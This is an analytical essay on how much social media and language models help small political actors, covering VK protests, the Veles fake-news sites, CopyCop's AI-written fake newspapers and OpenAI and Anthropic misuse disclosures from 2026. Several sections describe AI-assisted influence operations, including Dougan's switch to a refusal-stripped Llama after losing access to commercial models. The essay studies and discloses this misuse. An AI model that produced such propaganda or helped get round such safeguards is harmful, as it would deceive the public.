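Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly helped people who were already angry to coordinate. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. Pro-government candidates and parties won a larger share of the vote in cities with more VK users, and in a survey weeks before the election, people in those cities were less likely to say they were ready to protest. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where it is harder to organise a crowd. Big cities also had fewer protests when their users were split between VK and Facebook, even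 though people discussed the fraud on both networks, which suggests that coordination mattered more than information.

Activists created VK groups or events for the demonstrations in 87 of the 133 cities, mostly within days of the vote. Such a page needs a time, a place and a slogan, which anyone could write in a minute. The organisers also needed somewhere that sympathisers would all see the date and who else was going, and a language model could not have provided that.

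The protesters also depended on VK's owner. Russia's security service asked Durov to block opposition groups, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers. He refused, arguing that users would move to foreign competitors, but by 2014 he had lost control of the company. The protests had faded long before then. After clashes with police in Moscow in May 2012, the authorities charged more than 30 activists. VK had helped people protest more often than they otherwise would have, but the movement ended without any tangible achievement.

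### The website owners of Veles

In 2016, at least 100 websites supporting Donald Trump were registered in Veles, a town of around 50,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. Many were full of invented news. Most of the owners wanted advertising money and did not care who won, so they were not strictly political actors. But they did what a small propagandist would have to do, with little money, no staff and poor English.

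In *The Macedonian Teens Who Mastered Fake News*, Subramanian (2017) profiled an 18-year-old he calls Boris, who earned nearly $16,000 from two sites between August and November 2016. The average monthly salary in Macedonia was $371. Boris earned about $15 per thousand advertising impressions, so he would have needed roughly a million impressions to earn that much.

Boris wrote almost nothing himself. Several times a day he copied pro-Trump articles from American websites, retyping them where a site blocked copying. He spent his effort on distribution, posting the links in existing Facebook groups such as Friends Who Support President Donald J. Trump, under his own name and about 200 false profiles. He had bought the profiles for 10 to 50 cents each, or $20 to $100 in total. His most successful post drew 1,200 shares. For a week he also tried invented stories praising Bernie Sanders, but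 Sanders's supporters wanted proof, and the Trump groups were larger.

Others in Veles learned the trade from a paid course. For *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed people in the town in 2018 and took the course for $797. Its teacher, Mirko Ceselkoski, told students to build a Facebook page with between 500,000 and a million followers, to begin months in advance with accurate posts, and to spend up to $10 a day testing advertisements against one another. He recommended copying articles that were already popular, which also meant that students didn't have to sound American in their own writing. The three operators whom Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed earned about €1,000 a month on top of their other income. According to local hearsay, six residents made more than a million dollars each in 2016.

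The operation was more professional than it first appeared. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), an investigation by a network of reporters who cover organised crime, traced the first political site in Veles to Trajche Arsov, a lawyer with libertarian views. Arsov paid American and British writers, one of whom produced at least 670 articles under a pseudonym. Arsov said he hired them because Google required sites carrying its advertisements to publish original content.

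A language model would have helped Arsov much more than Boris, though it could not have got either man an audience on Facebook. Boris already got his text for free, while Arsov paid for articles that were original enough to meet Google's rules and fluent enough for American readers. A model could now write those articles, as models do for CopyCop, one exile's network of fake local newspapers.

The Veles sites probably did not change the election. Their stories were rarely among the most prominent of the campaign, according to research that Hughes and Waismel-Manor cite. Boris pointed out that the articles he copied were already circulating in the United States.

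### Dependence on Facebook's ranking

Facebook's feed distributed much of the content from pages like these. An internal company report found that troll farms (organisations that post provocative content in bulk, often under false identities) reached 140 million Americans a month in the run-up to the 2020 election. About 75% of the people who saw the material followed none of the pages, according to the Social Science Research Council. They saw it because Facebook's software recommended posts that had already drawn many comments and shares. According to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021), many of the farms were in Kosovo and Macedonia, and one of them ran the most popular page aimed at Black Americans.

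A publisher who relies on a social media feed can lose their audience in a day. Google suspended the advertisements on Boris's sites on 24 November 2016, and he abandoned the sites. In April 2018 Facebook removed all of Arsov's pages, which together had more than two million followers. "When [your] Facebook page is removed, you cannot work anymore," he told OCCRP. In January that year Facebook had announced that its feed would favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers, a rule that applied to honest small publishers as well as fake ones. By June it had introduced further measures to reduce the reach of pages run from abroad.

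Ceselkoski says that nobody tried to repeat 2016 at later elections, according to Truthmeter's *From Veles with clicks*. Facebook's records show otherwise, at least for the Balkans. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 networks that Facebook's owner, Meta, had removed for hiding who ran them. Thirty-six were run to make money, including 16 from the Balkans. The 49 networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook over eight months. This is far below the 140 million in the internal report, but the study covered only networks that Meta had caught and whose data it had kept.

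Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, while eight networks reached fewer than a thousand Facebook users each. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, reached the most people. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million, but 13 million saw its posts because unconnected users shared them. Fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw any network's material shared it, but most of the audience saw it through those shares.

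Rally Forge had a well-funded client and spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertisements. The second-largest network, a group in Kosovo, was closer to a small actor. It reached about 10.5 million people with six false accounts, a hijacked comedy page, and websites that copied Fox News. The group did not need to write anything, and it got its first audience from the comedy page.

It is less clear how much of this reach came from the ranking itself. In experiments during the same election, researchers gave some volunteers a chronological feed and others a feed without reshared posts. Both groups saw less from the deceptive networks, but they also used Facebook less overall. Too few of them had seen any such content for Appel and colleagues to tell whether the drop came from how the feeds selected posts or from lower use.

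### What the Internet Research Agency spent, and who saw its posts

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm with salaried staff and close links to the state, was a large actor, but it shows what an organised campaign cost before language models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, it employed hundreds of people, and in July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the project aimed at Americans. It had departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. Its budget was about $1.25 million a month, according to The Week's *The Russian digital agency Mueller indicted ran like 'a propaganda startup'*. A later Department of Justice complaint shows that only some of the wider project's work targeted the United States, so the American campaign cost at most that much.

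A language model could now do much of the writing and translating that those 80 people did. That would matter a great deal to someone who cannot pay 80 salaries, if it was the posts that produced the results.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and again after the election, and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. In the last month of the campaign, respondents received on average about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

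Most respondents saw fewer Russian posts than that average, because 1% of them accounted for 70% of all exposures and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Respondents saw most of the posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of what they received. The agency's other accounts reached almost nobody, so it is hard to see how more accounts with more text would have helped.

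Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who had received more Russian posts changed their views on policy, became more polarised or voted differently. They found no meaningful relationship. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on typical users, but it is weaker for the few people who received the most, because one per cent of 1,496 is 15 people, too few to reveal an effect confined to them. The result also does not cover Facebook, where up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's content over two years. In a summary for their research centre, Eady and colleagues say that the campaign "may still have had consequences" of other kinds.

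### Equalisation and normalisation

Political scientists were arguing about who would gain from the internet before any of these platforms existed. Supporters of the equalisation thesis expected cheap publishing to let newcomers compete with established parties. In *Politics as Usual* (2000), Michael Margolis and David Resnick instead expected the organisations that dominated politics offline to use their money and staff to dominate online too, a view that became known as normalisation. *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), by Matthew Hindman, supported a similar conclusion by showing that links and search engines sent most political traffic to a small number of sites, so almost anyone could speak online but few could expect an audience.

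The best evidence for equalisation is the gain that Petrova and colleagues found for new candidates, because established rivals used the same tool at the same time and did not clearly benefit. The group in Kosovo also fits, since it reached ten million Americans with six accounts and no money, which it could not have done by post.

The evidence on who gets attention favours normalisation. Twitter users received far more posts from news organisations and politicians than from Russian trolls, and a few of the deceptive networks on Facebook took most of the audience. In 2018 Barack Obama had more than 100 million Twitter followers, while lesser-known politicians usually had between several hundred and several thousand. A gain of 1% to 3% in donations is real but unlikely to unseat many incumbents. The Russian protests fit neither thesis well, because VK helped the protesters gather but also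 raised the ruling party's vote.

The gains for newcomers may also be specific to the period studied. The Twitter estimates cover 2009 to 2014, but Twitter began ranking its main feed by predicted interest only in 2016. Before that, a follower who opened the site at the right moment saw an unknown candidate's tweet in the same feed as a senator's. Ranking may have helped unknowns whose posts drew strong reactions and hurt the rest, but Petrova and colleagues' data end too early to test this.

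## CopyCop: one exile's network of fake local newspapers

Boris, the teenager in Veles, filled his websites with articles copied from American sites. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, filled a fake newspaper the same way until September 2023, when he switched to a language model. Researchers saved almost every article from before and after the switch, so they could measure what the model changed. Dougan is hard to classify as a small actor because, although he wrote the software that fills his sites, people linked to Russian military intelligence paid him and pro-Russian influencers brought the stories to readers.

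### From DCWeekly to more than 300 sites

Dougan served in the US Marines and then as a deputy sheriff in Palm Beach County, Florida. He fled to Moscow in 2016 after an investigation into computer hacking and extortion, according to an account in the AI Incident Database by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. He had already made fake websites to smear people, including his former employers. In Moscow he made a living as an IT consultant. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, that from 2021 Dougan also worked for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a think tank that the nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin helped to found.

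His site DCWeekly looked like a Washington news outlet, with an off-the-shelf professional design, a constant supply of new articles and made-up journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation, but similar sites soon appeared. One was the Miami Chronicle, whose slogan was "Giving the Florida News since 1937", although its web address dated from February 2024.

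Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on online threats, named the network CopyCop. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, released on 9 May 2024, described twelve connected sites that had published over 19,000 articles by that March, not counting DCWeekly's. The operators registered another 120 web addresses, nearly all of them over the next three days. Many had names like Red State Report. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found 1,041 invented journalists on the new sites, usually ten per site. A language model had evidently written their biographies, since they repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist".

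By September 2025, the analysts had counted more than 300 new sites that year, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At least 141 posed as French news outlets and 94 targeted Germany's federal election. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. About a quarter of the French addresses on the company's list are mirrors of other sites in the network, so the total overstates the variety.

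### DCWeekly before and after the language model

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with their own. They then switched mostly to rewriting stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day of rewriting ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Notes left in other articles showed that the operators had told the model to be cynical about NATO and to favour Republicans. They also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to choose which to run.

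Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the drop as a conservative baseline. But they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Dougan was receiving money from Moscow that year, so his budget may have grown.

They also tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary of the articles into 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. From these shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, they calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how mixed it is:

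H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

An article about only one topic scores zero. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, that is like going from articles split 92% to 8% between two topics to articles split 83% to 17%. This is only indirect evidence of a wider range of topics, because a site that published one story only about crime and one only about football each day would still score zero.

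The operators' sources are better evidence. When they copied articles, they could use only those that already had the right slant, whereas a model could add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one. The subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, even though the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether the operators intended this mixture.

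In the last test, the researchers showed ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period to American adults recruited online, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. Respondents rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above that of people who had not read them. Articles from the AI period were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents found the site equally credible in both periods (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1).

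The model therefore gave the operators more articles on a wider choice of material, with no clear loss of persuasiveness. But the study compares copied articles with rewritten ones, and other people had done the reporting for both. The respondents were paid to read the articles, and the study did not measure how many people read DCWeekly.

### Bulk rewrites and staged stories

Nearly all the content on CopyCop's sites is bulk rewriting of the kind that Wack and colleagues studied. In 2024 most of the sites automatically received a new article every hour. The remaining content is a few staged stories, each with its own forged evidence.

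In May 2024, a YouTube channel called "Justice pour Samir Hamdaoui" posted a staged video claiming that Hamdaoui, an Algerian student, had died in police custody after a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Paris. The man in the video blinked three times in nearly three minutes, when people normally blink about twelve times a minute, and someone had added white noise to the audio. A CopyCop site, Média Alternatif, then published an article embedding the video. Pro-Russian Telegram channels and influencers shared the article, some with the same slogan, "Down with Macron!" Other staged stories accused Zelenskyy of buying King Charles's former home and Ukraine of selling American weapons to a Mexican cartel. Recorded Future thinks the Center for Geopolitical Expertise probably prepared most of the staged material and Dougan some of it.

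The company's analysts attributed the network's impact to the staged stories. In June 2024 they found that the AI-written articles had received little to no amplification on social media, and that "human-crafted" content did significantly better. A year later, they checked 35 new sites aimed at Americans. Only six had carried original stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news.

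"Human-crafted" is a loose label, because AI probably produced some of the faces and voices in the staged videos. The videos differed from the articles mainly in the care and promotion they received. The operators made a few videos for particular targets and had people ready to share them, while the software generated thousands of articles that nobody promoted.

The rewrites may still help the staged stories by making the site look like a real newspaper. Someone who follows a link to an accusation against Zelenskyy finds it among weather, crime and celebrity news. Wack and colleagues think this was the main purpose of DCWeekly's copied content. That is plausible, but nobody has tested how much less a staged story would spread from an otherwise empty site.

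### What the view counts show

One post about Zelenskyy and the royal house drew over 250,000 views in 24 hours, and a post sharing the story about the Algerian student passed one million views. A view only means that a platform displayed the post, and one person can account for several. According to the research group Antibot4Navalny, fake accounts also helped spread the royal house story.

The post about the student story had a million views, but the video, the only evidence for the claim, had about 13,000. If all of those came from the post, about one in 77 displays of it led to a play of the video. Another staged video, in which a fake German journalist accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian company evade sanctions, had about 2,700 views by early June 2024. View counts also don't measure belief, since people share stories to mock or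 debunk them too.

Tens of thousands of social media users repeated DCWeekly's false report that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Some were members of the US Congress, which puts the story in Category Five of the Breakout Scale. Recorded Future's analysts say CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four.

### From OpenAI's models to Dougan's own server

At first the operators used commercial AI. Besides the note about GPT-3, analysts found that over 90 articles on one British-themed site contained an instruction to the model to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". The operators had pasted in the model's reply without reading it.

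Commercial AI services can cut a customer off. In spring 2024 Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems, according to Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service and described in The Washington Post's *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (2024). Some of the payments from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, came after that, when Dougan needed a new AI generator. The US Treasury has said the GRU also paid for his servers.

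According to Recorded Future's analysts, he moved to open-weight models, which he ran on these servers. Dougan said in January 2025 that he used an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. On French television he showed code that calls a program for running models locally. In February 2025 an article on one of his sites contained a stray model-generated message that gave the model's knowledge cut-off as January 2023, close to that of Meta's smallest Llama 3 model. The analysts identified two altered versions of that model as the likely candidates.

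But removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the software can only post answers automatically if they are in a fixed format. When the model failed, its remarks about the task ended up in the published articles. Dougan also complained at a Moscow round table that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, because he considered the Western ones biased, and he asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train them on.

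The network kept growing after it lost access to commercial AI, adding 300 sites in 2025. The smallest Llama 3 model runs on a single graphics card, and downloadable models have improved since its release in 2024. An AI company that bans someone like Dougan therefore slows him down and lowers the quality of his output somewhat, but it can no longer see what he does next.

### The hack of November 2026

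On 10 November 2026, hackers published messages, documents and other files from Dougan's computers. CORRECTIV's reporters checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending an email found in the files. The files are incomplete, and the reporters got them from an anonymous source.

They include payment receipts from Yuri Khoroshevsky, an employee of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. In August 2022 he sent 108,000 roubles, then worth about €1,500, "for August and the equipment", according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a summary of the German investigation. In 2025 Dougan complained about a budget of around $3,000 a month. Earlier press reports identified Khoroshevsky as a GRU officer, but the receipts do not prove it. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the centre and received no money for running DCWeekly.

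The files also contain a version of his publishing program, which had filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles, some in French, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its list included no German sites. Recorded Future had attributed the 94 sites aimed at Germany's election to the same network, and the German government blamed the centre for that campaign, but CORRECTIV found no concrete trace in the files of Dougan's involvement in it. Other people may therefore have made some of the 300 sites. Researchers also call the network Storm-1516, and some use that name for the wider operation behind the staged stories.

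That operation was still active in late 2026. It spread forgeries before two German state elections, and Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, attributes its significant reach in some cases to a network of influencers. It also tried to damage confidence in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). YAC News, a small outlet, reported in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) that the operation fabricated claims about three Democratic candidates for the US Senate.

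*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes Dougan as broke, largely forgotten and still offering his services to security officials who had tired of him. In March he was so angry about Russia's internet censorship that he talked of starting a public campaign against the regulator. Bernhard, who worked from the same files, still counts him as a member of the centre's team, which meets every few weeks.

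### Dougan without the Russian state

One person with technical skill could have managed most of Dougan's production. If a web address costs about $10 a year, 300 of them cost $3,000 a year, and Llama is free. Dougan's figure of $3,000 a month is about a four-hundredth of the Internet Research Agency's budget, although it leaves out the centre's staff and whatever the influencers received. A hobbyist with a decent job could have paid for the websites, and the language model raised Dougan's capabilities by saving him the salaries of writers and translators.

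The staged stories started with influencers who already had pro-Russian audiences, with Telegram channels in several languages, and sometimes with official accounts such as that of the Russian embassy in South Africa. Dougan could not have built this network with a language model. Without it, his hundreds of fake newspapers would probably have had almost no readers, as the 29 unused American sites suggest.

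Working alone, Dougan might still have had an occasional success. Some influencers share any story their followers will like, whoever made it, and Pizzagate spread from fringe forums without a state behind it. Nobody has counted the forged videos by lone authors that failed to spread, so it is impossible to say how much the Russian network improved the odds. But Dougan's partners could promote one story after another until one caught on, while a person working alone would have to find new distributors for each attempt.

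## Operations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Researchers who study a network like Dougan's see its finished articles and have to work out how he made them, whereas AI companies can read what an operator typed into the model and then search the internet for the output. OpenAI and Anthropic published more than a dozen such cases in 2026. The operators ranged from one man in rural Bangladesh to a Russian group with paid staff. All of them could generate as much text as they wanted, but few had anyone to distribute it.

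### Seven tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X whose main Russian-language channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI reported banning a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to the network. The users usually wrote prompts in Russian and generated posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some posts appeared under Rybar's name, and others on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to it. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached those accounts.

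The main user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, with very different results.

| Tweet | Views | Followers of the account | Views per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most seen | over 150,000 | over 600,000 | about 0.25 |
| Least seen | 57 | 827 | about 0.07 |

The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. If views had risen in proportion to followers, the larger account's tweet would have drawn about 41,000. It drew more than three times that, so follower count does not explain the whole gap. People who follow a popular account may share more of its posts, X's ranking may favour posts that do well early, or that tweet may have been the best of the seven.

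OpenAI thought the follower counts were a likelier explanation than the use of AI to write the text. The evidence for this is suggestive but not experimental. The tweets differed and were not randomly assigned to accounts, so the operators could have given the strongest one to the biggest account. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, possibly some time after the tweets went out. A proper test would rotate the same tweets among the same accounts over many batches to average out differences in wording. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so there is no comparison with human-written tweets on the same accounts.

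Even so, wording is unlikely to explain a gap of 2,600 to one. The pattern also resembles Eady and colleagues' finding that, in 2016, a few Internet Research Agency accounts supplied most of the agency's tweets that people received.

OpenAI's investigators held this view well before they found the Rybar batch. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now leads such investigations at the company, said in May 2024 that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). "You can generate the content", he said, but an operator without a credible way to get it to an audience will struggle. This view may be one reason OpenAI published the batch.

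Rybar also seems to have sold access to audiences. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services offered to unnamed clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paid publications in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Little of that money would have gone on writing, since ChatGPT was already doing it. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals and no mainstream news outlet that had repeated Rybar's posts. It rated the operation at the top end of Category Three.

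### Operators without an audience

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the people involved resemble the small actors researchers worried about in 2023. A man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, and a marketer in Kenya had Claude write tweets in batches of 50. The French agency LKM had about 70 websites and 8,913 articles, and a Malaysian election platform had about 1,000 fake accounts.

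Anthropic's investigators judge the uplift that hackers get from AI by its speed, scale and depth. These operators also gained a great deal in speed and scale. A writer producing five short articles a day would need about seven working years to write 8,913 of them. But using 29 Claude accounts instead of one does not bring in more readers, because the extra accounts only let their owner request more text.

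The view counts of Rybar's tweets give a rough idea of how far volume can make up for a lack of followers. If each of the Kenyan marketer's tweets drew 57 views, as Rybar's least-seen tweet did, a batch of 50 would get 2,850 views, and 53 batches would match the 150,000 views of Rybar's most-seen tweet. A model can write 53 batches in an afternoon. If those views all came from new people, generated text would be a substitute for followers.

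Those views would mostly come from the same people, however, because an account with 827 followers shows each tweet to much the same small group. Many of them will stop reading or unfollow long before the two-thousandth tweet. Reaching new people requires new accounts with their own followers. Even if each of the Malaysian platform's 1,000 accounts posted one tweet and got 57 views, the total would be 57,000, a little over a third of what one Rybar tweet got. Newly created fake accounts would probably do worse. In another operation that OpenAI disclosed in February, three new Facebook pages had almost no followers when Meta removed them.

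OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and criticised the building of data centres. CyberScoop found little evidence that this campaign, or a related one about technology and tariffs, got much attention outside its own network of accounts. OpenAI rated the two campaigns Category One and Category Two. Many Americans already had strong feelings about data centres, which ought to have improved the chance that a platform's ranking would pick up a post from an unknown account. Neither campaign was obviously the work of a small actor, so a lack of staff is probably not why they failed.

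Owning a means of distribution may not be enough either. Anthropic also disclosed activity by outlets tied to the MEK, an exiled Iranian group that, as the Mujahedin, was among Khomeini's rivals in 1979. The group has its own broadcast channels, which most exile movements lack, yet the operation received a low rating on the Breakout Scale, possibly because most people who watch a movement's channels already support it. The scale does not measure whether an operation keeps supporters loyal, so the outlets may still have been useful to the group. But the rating does suggest that broadcast channels are less useful than Khomeini's mosques were, because people went to the mosques whether or not they supported him.

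Operators with money can buy an audience. OpenAI's clearest example is a scam with no political purpose. A network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency and paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Those who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and that the targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement. The chatbot held a separate conversation with every person who arrived, an ability that also matters for politics. But the scammers could pay for more advertisements with the money they took from victims, whereas a lone activist who wins someone over gets a vote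 or a signature and has to find the advertising budget elsewhere.

### Articles that editors published

Other operators used audiences that newspapers and broadcasters had already built. Anthropic's cases include a radio station in the Central African Republic and editors at Sputnik, the Russian state news outlet. Sputnik has a state's money and staff, so a model saves its editors some work but doesn't bring them new readers. Radio can also reach people who cannot read, as cassettes did in Iran.

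A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote long articles about African politics that appeared on news sites in several countries. Many carried the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen and worked for an "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but found no trace of him in Norway's national research register or the university's library. The photograph published with his name matched that of a law student in St Petersburg on an old Russian networking site for lawyers.

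The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some covered local matters, such as the South African subsidiary of a German arms manufacturer. The user's manager sent detailed feedback in Russian on some of the drafts. The user also asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. One article published by a news site in Ghana contained a garbled sentence because somebody had simply deleted the dashes, so nobody at the site seems to have read it closely.

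The same user's Facebook pages, which posed as African news outlets, did badly, and one had about 3,000 followers. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four solely because news sites had published some of the articles.

A campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, comes closer to the work of a small political actor because it concerned one man's court case. The people behind it used ChatGPT from Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI connected the activity in Pakistan to an actor working for hire but did not name a client.

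On 14 and 15 October 2025, the campaign created several Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. It filled them with short general news items and added articles about Rudnev, which ChatGPT had translated from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Other accounts in the network then commented on the articles, sometimes supporting Rudnev and sometimes criticising Argentina's legal system. Instructions in the chats called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. The pages attracted a few hundred followers each, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions, comments and shares in total. Most of the campaign's comments were replies to its own articles.

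The campaign tried to reach a larger audience by posting complaints under music posts on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". One reader replied "eh????". Some complaints linked to an article that supposedly refuted the magazine. The article had a Spanish-speaking journalist's byline, and a Russian-speaking member of the network had edited it with ChatGPT the day before it appeared. Several regional news sites in Argentina published the campaign's articles, though OpenAI could not find out how the articles got there. OpenAI placed this campaign, too, at the low end of Category Four.

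The strongest evidence that AI can help influence operators get articles past editors comes from an Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", one of two in its October disclosure, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft the emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles at about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). That is six or seven a month, which two or three freelancers could manage without AI.

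The operators may have gained more from the quality of the English than from its quantity. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. If he is right, an actor who writes poor English but can reach sympathetic editors can use a language model to get published and reach the outlets' readers. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, though it could not identify the firm. The same service would suit a small party or an exile movement, which could also use it openly and under real names.

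Linvill's judgement about what the operators could have done without AI is an informed guess, because nobody has a set of their earlier rejected articles to compare. The outlets also differed in how hard it was to get published in them. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names Middle East Monitor, a British site that carried at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News. It also names the American site Daily Kos, but one of the personas posted there in a community section that anyone can join. Staff do not review posts in that section before they appear, so an article there does not show whether an editor could have spotted the fake.

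It is also unclear how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but few of them may have seen any particular article. The articles often drew little comment or reaction, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

### "Dark Clark" and the schools of Lima

The other operation in the October disclosure, "Dark Clark", is the only operation OpenAI has ever rated Category Five. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) and Johnson both report this rating. The operators worked from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI did not attribute them to any government agency, but found that they took a special interest in Politology. That organisation grew out of the network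 of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had financed the Internet Research Agency.

The operators were not a small actor. Through an invented woman called Mia Clark, they appear to have controlled a think tank, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a source of research on Latin America's Indian diaspora. It employed people in the region to do interviews and write reports, apparently without their knowing that Russians were behind it. The operators' chats covered wage scales, hiring and dismissals. According to NPR, OpenAI likened the arrangement to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and also used real people to do the work.

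ChatGPT wrote little of what the public saw. The operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI saw them create campaign material with it in only a minority of cases. That material included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim, which is good evidence that the rumour had spread, though the denial would also have passed it on to people who had not heard it.

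The Category Five rating depends on a different episode. The operators reported that in May they had emailed schools, posing as the education authority for Lima, Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom some Ukrainians admire and whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

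One forged email started a story that spread from a school in Lima to a politician in Europe, and the operators needed no followers of their own. The schools obeyed what looked like an official instruction, and reporters and the politician repeated the story because the subject already angered people. A language model might have improved the email's Spanish, but forgers wrote such letters long before ChatGPT. The method is cheap, so a small actor could have used it with or without AI.

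The Russian operators may not have caused the event. News reports confirm that it took place, but the account of the email comes from the operators themselves. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and warned that it could not take their claims of impact at face value.

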